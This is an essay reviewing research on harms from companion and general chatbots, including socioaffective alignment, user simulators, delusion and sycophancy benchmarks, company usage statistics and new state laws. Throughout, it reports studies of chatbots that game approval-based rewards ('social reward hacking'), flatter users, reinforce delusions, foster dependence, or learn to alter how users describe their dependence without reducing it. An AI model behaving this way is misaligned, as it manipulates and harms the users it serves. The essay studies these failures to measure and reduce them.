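Even if a planner worked on real people, it would be deciding how they should live. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for judging that decision. It defines *socioaffective alignment* as aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how the relationship changes that person. The paper describes three dilemmas: whether to serve the user's present wants or long-term benefit, how to protect the user's ability to make their own choices, and how to balance good AI companionship against the need for human connection. Picano and Niyato settle the third in advance by defining the displacement of human relationships as harm.

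One reason for steering is that the chatbot influences the user anyway. Kirk and colleagues warn of *social reward hacking*, in which an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings while harming the user's well-being. They also cite evidence that people are more inclined to take advice from those they feel close to. A chatbot that does whatever an attached user asks may therefore be following a preference it helped to create. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) points out that the comfort of a long emotional exchange doesn't feel like a loss, so the user may not notice.

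The case against choosing replies this way is that adults may have good reasons for choosing a companion, and some have few people to turn to. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that chatbots should have a legal-style duty to act in their users' interests. It answers the objection that such a chatbot might refuse to recommend a vape by saying that the chatbot should be an adviser, not a moral authority. Picano and Niyato's planner doesn't fit that description well, because it changes how the chatbot treats people without necessarily telling them why. It also frequently misidentifies their stage, so it would often misjudge what they needed.

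Interviews with companion users offer some support to both sides. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users, some of whom felt stigmatised by the safety mechanisms meant to protect them. The participants also recognised risks such as emotional dependency but kept using companions. That could be a considered choice or a sign of dependence, and the interviews don't show which. As a group, the participants rejected both banning companions and leaving them unregulated. Eom and colleagues recruited participants from online communities for companion users, so people who had quit were probably underrepresented.

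The objection is much weaker when a chatbot merely stops encouraging attachment, because this takes away none of the user's choices about their own life. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. Following this recommendation doesn't require estimating anyone's stage. Even so, it can hurt people who are already attached. *Affective AI Safety* notes that safety interventions, like other changes to a companion, have left users with grief comparable to that of losing a human relationship.

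Active redirection needs a stronger justification, which the user's agreement could provide. Kirk and colleagues suggest helping users recognise patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse on reflection, and using rational persuasion to support a change if they want it. A developer could explain the planner at sign-up and let users choose how much risk to tolerate. Changes to that setting could take effect after a few days, so that users couldn't remove the protection in the middle of an intense conversation.

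*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends controls that work even without a planner. It advises letting users delete the chatbot's memories, reset the relationship or leave without emotional pressure, and designing the chatbot to let conversations end naturally. These controls make leaving easier but don't push anyone to leave, so they may do little for a user who no longer wants to.

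## How users adapt and how well they can be predicted

Picano and Niyato's planner approves a risky reply if its model predicts that redirecting the user to other people would still work later. Every system that looks ahead depends on a similar prediction, and researchers make these predictions in three main ways.

The safety game uses a worst-case bound, which covers everything the user might do within a range the designer chooses. A statistical model fitted to records of behaviour gives each possible response a probability. A language model playing a user can react to any message, so it is the easiest of the three to use with a chatbot, but nothing ensures that it reacts as a person would.

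### Customers who are too easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind with live participants. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves airline and shop customers over several turns. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the role, then had 31 language models play it in the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

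The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Simulated customers volunteered their order details early, stayed polite and rarely complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An index from 0 to 100 measures how closely simulators match people, averaging four kinds of behaviour together with the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. In a small test, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 when a prompt described how simulated customers differ from people.

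A simulated customer this helpful makes a safety test too lenient when the danger comes from what real people leave out. For example, the popcorn chatbot would look safe if a simulated child mentioned that the bowl was metal.

Simulators can also make a test too strict. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of the shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time. Luck probably explains part of the first gap, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs each, and a task the agent failed five times partly by chance will tend to look easier when tested again.

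Their comparison between groups avoids that problem. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer relying on simulation would therefore have misjudged the agent's success rate by more for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom it also succeeded less often.

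Simulated users also stay when real ones would leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulators with 2,790 real sales conversations whose outcomes are known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. The simulators were least accurate for people who decided not to buy. Leaving protects customers from pressure and teaches the seller that pressure can drive them away, so an agent trained on customers who never leave could learn to push harder. Tests of a trained agent could overstate the harm, because simulated customers sit through pressure that real ones would have escaped.

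*SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, concludes that simulators can be an effective and cheap substitute for human evaluation. The disagreement is partly about what simulators are used for, since one that ranks two assistants correctly can still misestimate how often each causes harm.

### Who objects to a false claim

For delusional spiralling, it matters most whether users object when a chatbot agrees with something false. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's claims. Huang gave a language model each conversation up to that point, had it write the user's next message, and compared the result with the real message.

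Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time after both. Splitting the conversations by whether the assistant was right revealed why:

| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |
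| Challenged the user correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |

The simulator mostly reacted to errors, even errors it was supposed to believe. If a chatbot endorsed a false claim ten times in a row and these rates applied independently each time, about 27% of real users would never object, compared with one in 6,000 simulated users. A sycophancy test using this simulator would be far too lenient, because the simulated user would interrupt nearly every spiral before it developed.

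Showing the simulator real users' messages from similar conversations did not help. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, reduced the rate at which it objected to falsehoods the assistant had endorsed from 56.6% to 41.3%. Simulators built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came closer to people in how differently they treated challenges and endorsements, but they objected far too often, with Sonnet objecting after half of all challenges.

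Huang had not planned the split by correctness, and language models supplied the labels. The comparison also leaves out users who quit instead of replying. Still, modest labelling errors could not explain a 46-point gap, and labels from a second model showed the same pattern for challenges.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models also had trouble reproducing changes of opinion. In its paired experiment, 391 people rated their opinion on a topic before and after reading three messages from peers. Each person had a simulated counterpart with the same background, starting opinion and messages.

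### The people an average leaves out

A simulator can fail by missing things that people do or by inventing things they don't. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured both for 24 simulators. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, had a language model describe how each user behaved, and grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters. The measure of missed behaviour is

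$$\sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ is the share of simulated ones. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the measure of invented behaviour. The best simulators scored about 0.26 for missed behaviour on coding, while two matched groups of real users scored 0.025. Combining two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than either did alone.

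A simulator that misses a dangerous behaviour makes a test more lenient, and one that invents a dangerous behaviour makes it stricter. But a simulator can score well overall while leaving out most of a small group of users. Suppose vulnerable people make up 2% of real users and 0.1% of simulated ones, and everything else matches. The formula gives 0.04, far better than any simulator Mehri and colleagues tested, yet the test would include almost none of the kind of people that the chatbot trained on simulated approval learned to exploit.

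Researchers therefore build simulators of vulnerable users, but they have no good standard for judging them. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a human annotator matched all 40 simulated conversations to the right patient profile from ten candidates. This shows that the simulator sticks to its profile, but not that it talks like a real patient. Mental-health professionals rated the simulated patients in *SimAI* (2026) as realistic, though the paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the simulator works the way real patients' minds do. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental-health chatbots, points out that clinicians giving such ratings may be comparing the chats with therapy sessions, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

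*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users who had traits such as psychosis and insecure attachment. It describes these users as approximations that nobody has calibrated to real patients. Such a test can find failures worth fixing, but a chatbot that passes may still fail with real patients who have these traits.

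### The cost of guarding against everyone

Oh and colleagues found that avoiding the need to predict people by guarding against everything they might do was unworkable, even in their racing simulator. A rival driver could swerve into the car at any moment, so a filter designed for the worst case would never let two cars run side by side, and nobody could overtake. They instead trained their filters against the game's ordinary opponents, and they suspect this is one reason the reduction in collisions was not statistically significant.

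Similarly, almost any useful answer from a chatbot could harm somebody. If the assumed range of users includes a person with an eating disorder who tries to eat less than every calorie count they see, the chatbot can't discuss nutrition. Excluding that person lets the chatbot discuss nutrition again, but the guarantee no longer covers one of the people who most need protection.

An evaluation can sensibly start with a narrow range of simulated users. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a first version with ten personas. That version leaves out young people because judging safety for them raises many questions of its own, so passing it is not evidence that a system is safe for teenagers.

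Some robotics researchers adjust the range as the robot becomes more or less certain about the person. A chatbot could similarly discuss calories with most people and become more careful when someone shows signs of an eating disorder. This is the most promising compromise, but it would not protect the many people with eating disorders who hide the signs.

### Learning to exploit a cautious machine

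People also change their behaviour once they know how a machine behaves. If self-driving cars always give way, human drivers may learn to cut in front of them. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) models this and finds that constant caution can increase the danger for everyone.

In their model, humans and machines meet repeatedly, and each either yields or pushes ahead. Humans drift towards whatever has paid better, and ignore the small chance of a crash. The numbers below come from a simulated narrow road with gravel at the sides, using settings chosen to resemble the incentives at a stop-sign junction:

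| Human | Machine | Human's reward | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | Yields | 65.5 | 0.078% |
| Pushes ahead | Yields | 96.8 | 0.109% |
| Yields | Pushes ahead | 17.9 | 0.109% |
| Pushes ahead | Pushes ahead | −69.2 | 0.147% |

In one of the three learning rules that Zhang and colleagues combine, the share $h$ of humans who yield changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = h(1-h)\,\big(R_{\text{yield}} - R_{\text{push}}\big)$$

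where each $R$ is a human's average reward for that choice. Against a machine that always yields, the bracket is $65.5-96.8$, or about −31. It stays negative, so eventually every human pushes ahead. If most humans yield at first, the risk starts near 0.078% and climbs to 0.109%, an increase of 40%. A test run in the first week would miss it.

Their remedy is for the machine to push ahead some of the time. If it yields in a share $q$ of encounters, the bracket becomes $-31.3\,q + 87.2\,(1-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is below about 74%. Humans therefore learn to yield if the machine yields just under 74% of the time. The crash risk then settles at about 0.086%, which is lower than the long-run risk under constant caution.

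The remedy is weaker than this example suggests. Zhang and colleagues simulated four types of encounter, and in two of them constant yielding was still the safest policy, because two hesitant drivers can also create a hazard. Caution backfired in this example and in one other type, which they compare to an ordinary lane change. In that type, a human who meets a machine that pushes ahead does about as well by pushing back (40.3) as by yielding (40.8). Given those numbers, the machine would have to push ahead nearly 99% of the time to make humans yield, and the risk would fall only from 0.0730% to 0.0728%.

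If the safety guarantee were perfect, a defender of worst-case design could also reply that it already covers drivers who push ahead, so exploitation should slow the machine down without making it less safe. But in the simulation, random errors can still send a car onto the gravel at speed, and Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned filters to leave some risk too, so it matters how often people push ahead. A worst-case calculation ignores frequency, so it doesn't account for its own caution making risky behaviour more common.

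The simulations involved no human participants, but Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which people played alongside bots that always cooperated, and most of the people eventually exploited them. With a chatbot, concealment may be a more worrying adaptation than exploitation. Someone who finds that mentioning loneliness always brings a suggestion to call a friend may stop mentioning it, and the chatbot would lose the cue it depends on. This is speculation, but a developer could check whether people disclose less after they first receive a protective reply.

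### Earlier and smaller corrections

People's reactions also depend on how a machine intervenes. In the racing study by Oh and colleagues, drivers felt more in control with the gradual filter than with the one that took over at the last moment. Twenty-nine people used each filter and 25 used neither. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, so simply believing they had help could not explain the differences.

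The researchers measured the distance between each driver's steering and pedal inputs and the inputs the car received. It averaged 0.184 with the gradual filter and 0.305 with the last-moment one, although the gradual filter was active more often. Drivers with the last-moment filter also found the AI's actions significantly less predictable than drivers who had no AI help did.

Comfort can affect safety because people switch off what annoys them. Oh and colleagues mention drivers who disable working lane-keeping systems because the car seems to bounce between the lane markings. A filter that drivers tolerate may therefore prevent more accidents than one that is slightly better in theory. The participants were unpaid volunteers from one university. They used a filter for only ten minutes, which is too short to show whether they would come to tolerate it, switch it off or take more risks because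 of it.

d’Oleire Uquillas, in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*, Princeton's account of the study, suggests extending the approach to surgical robots and household devices. A chatbot is a harder case. A steering correction of half the size is easy to define, but half of a warning about a delusion is not.

### Turning the model against the user

A model that predicts users well enough to foresee how a reply could harm someone could also help an operator cause that harm or sell the person something. Language models are already persuasive without such a predictive model. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot instructed to argue for it could strengthen their belief in it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) cites controlled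 experiments in which arguments by language models matched or beat human ones in persuasiveness, especially when personalised.

Bajcsy and Fisac reply that their safety game never needs to know which responses are most likely. This reply works best for crude filters. The game scores every possible message by the worst that could follow, and a malicious operator could simply pick the message with the lowest score. If the game allows for a very wide range of behaviour, that message might harm somebody through a response this particular user would probably never make. As the range narrows to what this user would really do, the filter becomes less cautious and more useful, but the scores also become a better guide to which message would hurt them.

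Narrowing the range also brings likelihoods back in. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, built a system called SLIDE for a robot arm that shares a table with a person. Each wants one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles, and neither knows the other's choice. The robot can influence the person by reaching first. A learned model predicts how the person will respond to the robot's plan, and SLIDE guards against the worst of the likelier responses. In simplified form, the range is

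$$\{\,a^{\text{H}} : P(a^{\text{H}} \mid \text{situation},\ \text{robot's plan}) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where $a^{\text{H}}$ is a human action and $\delta$ is a cut-off. The game still treats everything inside this set alike, but the system needs estimated probabilities to decide what belongs in it.

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy compared three ranges in 1,000 trials with a simulated person:

| Human movements the robot guards against | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
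|---|---|---|---|
| All within the arm's limits | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Likely ones, predicted without the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Likely ones, predicted from the robot's plan (SLIDE) | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. Predicting the person's movements alone saved almost no time. Nearly all of the time saved came from predicting how the person would respond to the robot, which is also the most useful kind of prediction for manipulating someone.

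SLIDE influences people only when it can still avoid failure, and the failure here, losing a mug, harms nobody. But the method accepts any goal and any definition of failure. A company could define the goal as a purchase and failure as the customer's bankruptcy, and the method would then search for the most effective pressure that stops short of bankruptcy.

So the reply holds for a filter with a broad, fixed range, but not for one that learns a detailed model of each user. With the second kind, protection depends on who controls the model and what they optimise. Bajcsy and Fisac also propose securing the filter so that unauthorised people can't remove or alter it. That would stop an intruder but not a company authorised to change its own product, and they acknowledge that standards and regulatory oversight would be necessary. Detailed user models may add only modest danger if the company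 already trains on users' approval, since that training can produce manipulation without an explicit model of any user.

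## Measuring and limiting harm in deployed systems

Nobody can yet predict users' behaviour well, so developers of deployed chatbots also have to look for harm as it develops. Harm that builds up slowly is easy to miss because most published measurements cover a single reply, conversation or week.

### Following the same person

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of poor mental health ten times, which may only be curiosity about the subject if it happens within one conversation, but may be a worsening condition if it happens over ten weekly sessions. The amount of text is about the same, so a system that judges the passage of time by the length of the text can't tell the two cases apart. Mitchell and colleagues want evaluations to account for the real time between messages and between sessions.

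Repeated measurements also show things that a single one hides. Suppose two people fill in a questionnaire on dependence every two weeks, scored from 0 to 100:

| Week | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Second person | 20 | 22 | 28 | 38 |

The two people look identical at week 6, but the second person's score has nearly doubled and is rising faster each time, by 2, then 6, then 10. If that continues, the next score will be 52. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating such records as a dynamic system. Researchers would estimate how fast a person is changing, look for *inflection points* where the rate shifts, and ask whether the person is heading for a safe resting point or an unsafe one.

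Acceleration is harder to detect than overall change. If each score has a random error of five points, the estimate of how much the rise grows each fortnight also has an error of about five points, which is more than the four points of growth in this example. The overall change of 18 points would still be clear. Detecting acceleration takes more frequent or more precise measurements than most studies collect.

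Someone also has to measure recovery after an intervention. If the second person's score fell from 38 to 29 in the month after a protective change to the chatbot, they would be halfway back to where they started. To rule out a fall that would have happened anyway, the test needs similar people who didn't get the change. The same goes for the harm itself. If users' average score rises from 20 to 32 over a term while non-users' rises from 20 to 27, the estimated effect of the chatbot is

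$$(32-20)-(27-20)=5$$

and not 12. That estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is why random assignment helps.

Psychologists already have scales for many of these outcomes, and newer ones cover compulsive chatbot use, emotional attachment and dependence. Mitchell and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of well-being, one based on pleasure and satisfaction and the other on growth and purpose. A flattering chatbot could plausibly make users more satisfied without helping them grow or find purpose.

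Questionnaires are slow, so some researchers have a model estimate questionnaire scores from what people write. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a starting point but warn that the estimates are only weak approximations without proper validation, and that people who never mention a symptom may still have it. They also suggest using such measurements as a training reward. However, a chatbot rewarded for a low estimated dependence score might learn to change how people write about their dependence without reducing it.

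### Tests that play out a conversation

Before release, developers can at least test how a model behaves as a conversation develops. In Paech's *Spiral-Bench*, one language model plays a highly suggestible person, the tested model replies for 20 turns, and a third model counts instances of protective and risky behaviour and rates the strength of each. Protective behaviour includes pushing back, calming things down and suggesting help, while risky behaviour includes flattery, reinforcing a delusion and claiming to be conscious. When the test appeared in summer 2025, The Decoder reported scores from above 86 for OpenAI's o3 down to 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

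Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether such scores describe the product people use. Automated tests reach a model through its API, the connection meant for software. The researchers started conversations from 14 of Paech's opening prompts, both through the API and by pasting messages into the ChatGPT website by hand, for 56 conversations in all. Two research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much risky behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred people to help 40 times as often. GPT-5, however, did somewhat worse on the website.

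A model can also change while its name stays the same, so a score can be out of date within two months. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT's GPT-5 showed about ten times as much risky behaviour as protective behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

Averages also hid differences in timing. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is better for someone whose delusion is growing. The sample is small and the two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours), so the large differences between versions are more reliable than the small ones.

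Some similar-sounding tests cover only one reply. Kaffee and colleagues built INTIMA from 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT. They derived 31 kinds of user behaviour, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and used language models to write 368 matching prompts. Each tested model answers each prompt once, and another model rates how strongly the answer encourages companionship or keeps a boundary. The four models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and tended to set fewer boundaries when the user seemed more vulnerable. This is worrying, but the test can't show whether a model would set a boundary three messages later. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's labels across a conversation, at each turn where a simulated user discloses something.

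MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the broadest test of recent models. The benchmark tests ten models on 809 measures in six situations each, for a total of 48,540 simulated conversations. Half of the situations involve a teenager. A simulated user pursues a hidden goal and raises certain points at set moments, so every model receives the same critical turns.

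Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they almost always invited the user to keep talking, refraining only 1.7% of the time. Some failures took several turns to appear. For example, one model gave a balanced view of a job offer, but when the user pressed for an answer, it told them to turn the offer down.

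These figures come from stress tests and, as the MIT team states, don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use or how it affects people. Experts found 81.4% of the sampled conversations realistic, but the users were still simulated. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' tests, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, all while typing to ChatGPT, which responded approvingly. A test like this can count the referral as a success even though no real person was helped. Simulated users' readiness to object to falsehoods further limits what these tests can show about real people.

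### Replaying real histories

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, avoided simulated users by drawing on the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They cut out 589 stretches of up to about 20 messages and asked a range of older and newer models to write the next reply at each point. A judge model then looked for 16 behaviours, which the researchers grouped into five categories. The table gives the average rate for three categories:

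| Who wrote the replies | Delusional | Sycophantic | Discouraging harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.9% | 5.0% |

The small Qwen model looks safest in the first two columns and worst in the third, so a single overall score would hide a serious failing. Newer, larger and more deliberate models were not consistently better.

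The top row overstates the progress. Moore and colleagues chose these stretches because the original replies were harmful, so almost any new attempt would look better. When they reran GPT-4o on conversations that had mostly been with GPT-4o originally, its delusional rate was 50.3%. GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement on that.

Chatbots responded less safely when the conversation history was longer. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, they failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, which rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the conversation. In a separate analysis that controlled for the chatbot's earlier behaviour, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and reduced the discouragement of harm by about 4, but flattery did not measurably change.

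In DelusionEval, the researchers discard each reply from the tested model and continue with the original log. Even if the model's reply to the third message would have calmed the user, it still has to answer a fourth message written to a chatbot that encouraged them. DelusionEval therefore tests whether a model can recover from another chatbot's bad answers, which matters, but it doesn't test how the model's own replies would change what the user says next. Spiral-Bench preserves this feedback loop but uses a simulated user instead of a real person. Moore and colleagues also leave out memory features, and caution that a good score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

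### What companies report from real use

OpenAI has the logs that outside researchers lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

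For suicide, the first column counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the first column corresponds to about 560,000 people in the top row and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so these figures can't simply be added up.

Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so the estimated rate would be more than twice the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that small changes in method can shift its estimates a lot.

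A weekly share also can't show whether anyone is getting worse. If the same people show heightened attachment every week, 0.15% of a stable user base is affected over a year, which would suggest lasting dependence in a small group. If different people show it each week, 7.8% are affected, which would suggest brief episodes in a much larger group. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by following accounts over time, but its published figures don't separate them.

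The company also reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies related to emotional reliance. These fell by about 80% in real traffic compared with the August version, by 94% (from 50% to 3%) in an automated test of difficult conversations, and by 42% when clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. The three reductions come from different comparisons, so they needn't match, but quoting only the largest would mislead. They all measure changes in ChatGPT's replies, not in how users fared.

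### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be weakening the user's judgement. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows any of this directly, so the study mostly measures *potential*, meaning whether the conversation is of a kind that could disempower the user.

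According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. These rates are per conversation, not per person, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's.

The rates varied greatly by topic. About 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed potential for disempowerment, and about 0.57% showed signs that it had happened. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then said they regretted it. Users mostly asked for this help themselves, so reducing flattery alone would not stop them from handing decisions to Claude.

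Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to others. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favourably. Later ratings can therefore help identify messages that users regret sending, but not delusions, because deluded users still think the advice was good.

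Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common in conversations that users rated. Anthropic can't say why, but its users or the kinds of conversations they rated may have changed. Because of privacy restrictions, the researchers could only examine conversations in isolation, so they couldn't check whether individual users were becoming more reliant on Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

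### Which part of the loop each safeguard changes

Developers have put several kinds of protection into use:

| Safeguard | What it acts on | What the published tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | The chatbot's replies | Replies |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | The chatbot's replies | Replies |
| Switching to a safer model | Which policy answers | No separate result in OpenAI's 2025 account |
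| Safety notes kept between conversations | What the chatbot knows about the user | Replies in staged high-risk cases |
| Crisis referral | What the user does outside the chat | Whether the referral appears |
| Break reminders | How long the user stays | No separate result in OpenAI's 2025 account |
| Age limits | Which users get which replies | Replies to simulated teenagers |
| Limits on memory or session length | How much of the past shapes the next reply | Replies after longer and shorter histories |

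Most of the evidence, including the system cards that companies publish with new models, concerns the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

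Whether a safeguard is built into a model or added to a product affects whom it protects. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website. Another company that builds a companion app on the same model doesn't automatically get that prompt. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant reports tests of the model without such product-level safeguards, which check the model's underlying behaviour but not the whole product.

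The closest thing in use to a safeguard against slow harm is a record of warning signs carried between conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI described short factual summaries of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries don't yet cover dependence or delusions. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT treat someone as a risk in a later conversation.

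Age limits change who uses a system, but only if the company knows which users are children. Even then, the model has to behave differently with them. In the MIT tests, models were 20 percentage points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without wording that encourages dependence. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots answered single messages from teenagers well, which masked failures in longer conversations.

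Shorter sessions look promising because GPT-5.4 behaved worse in the replays when it had a long conversation history. Starting a new session removes the chatbot's earlier replies from its context, but the user still remembers them and can paste the old conversation into the new one. Replays can't show whether forcing a session to end would calm the user or upset them.

Break reminders would be among the easiest safeguards to test properly. A company could randomly vary when the reminder appears, then record whether people stop, how soon they return and how they feel some weeks later. Because a reminder is a mild intervention, the trial would raise few of the ethical problems of testing a more flattering chatbot.

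### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 followed in January 2026. As enacted, they require the following:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship |
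| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services |
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | At the start, and at least every three hours of continued use |
| Break reminders | At least every three hours, for known minors | None |
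| Regular reports to the state | Yearly from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The attorney general can seek penalties |

Both laws regulate particular messages and some product features. The three-hour rules account for time only within a continuing interaction, and neither law requires companies to measure whether users become more isolated, deluded or dependent. California's yearly count of referrals comes closest, but a rise could mean more distress, better detection or more false alarms, and the count doesn't show what happened to people afterwards.

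New York's repeated notice also rests on the untested assumption that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot helps them. It may help people who have started to think of the chatbot as human, but some of these people are also lonely, and researchers have warned that such reminders could deepen a lonely person's distress. The notice may make no difference to someone whose delusion is about something else. A notice every three hours would have reached Allan Brooks up to 100 times in his 300 hours of use, but he already knew that he was talking to a chatbot.
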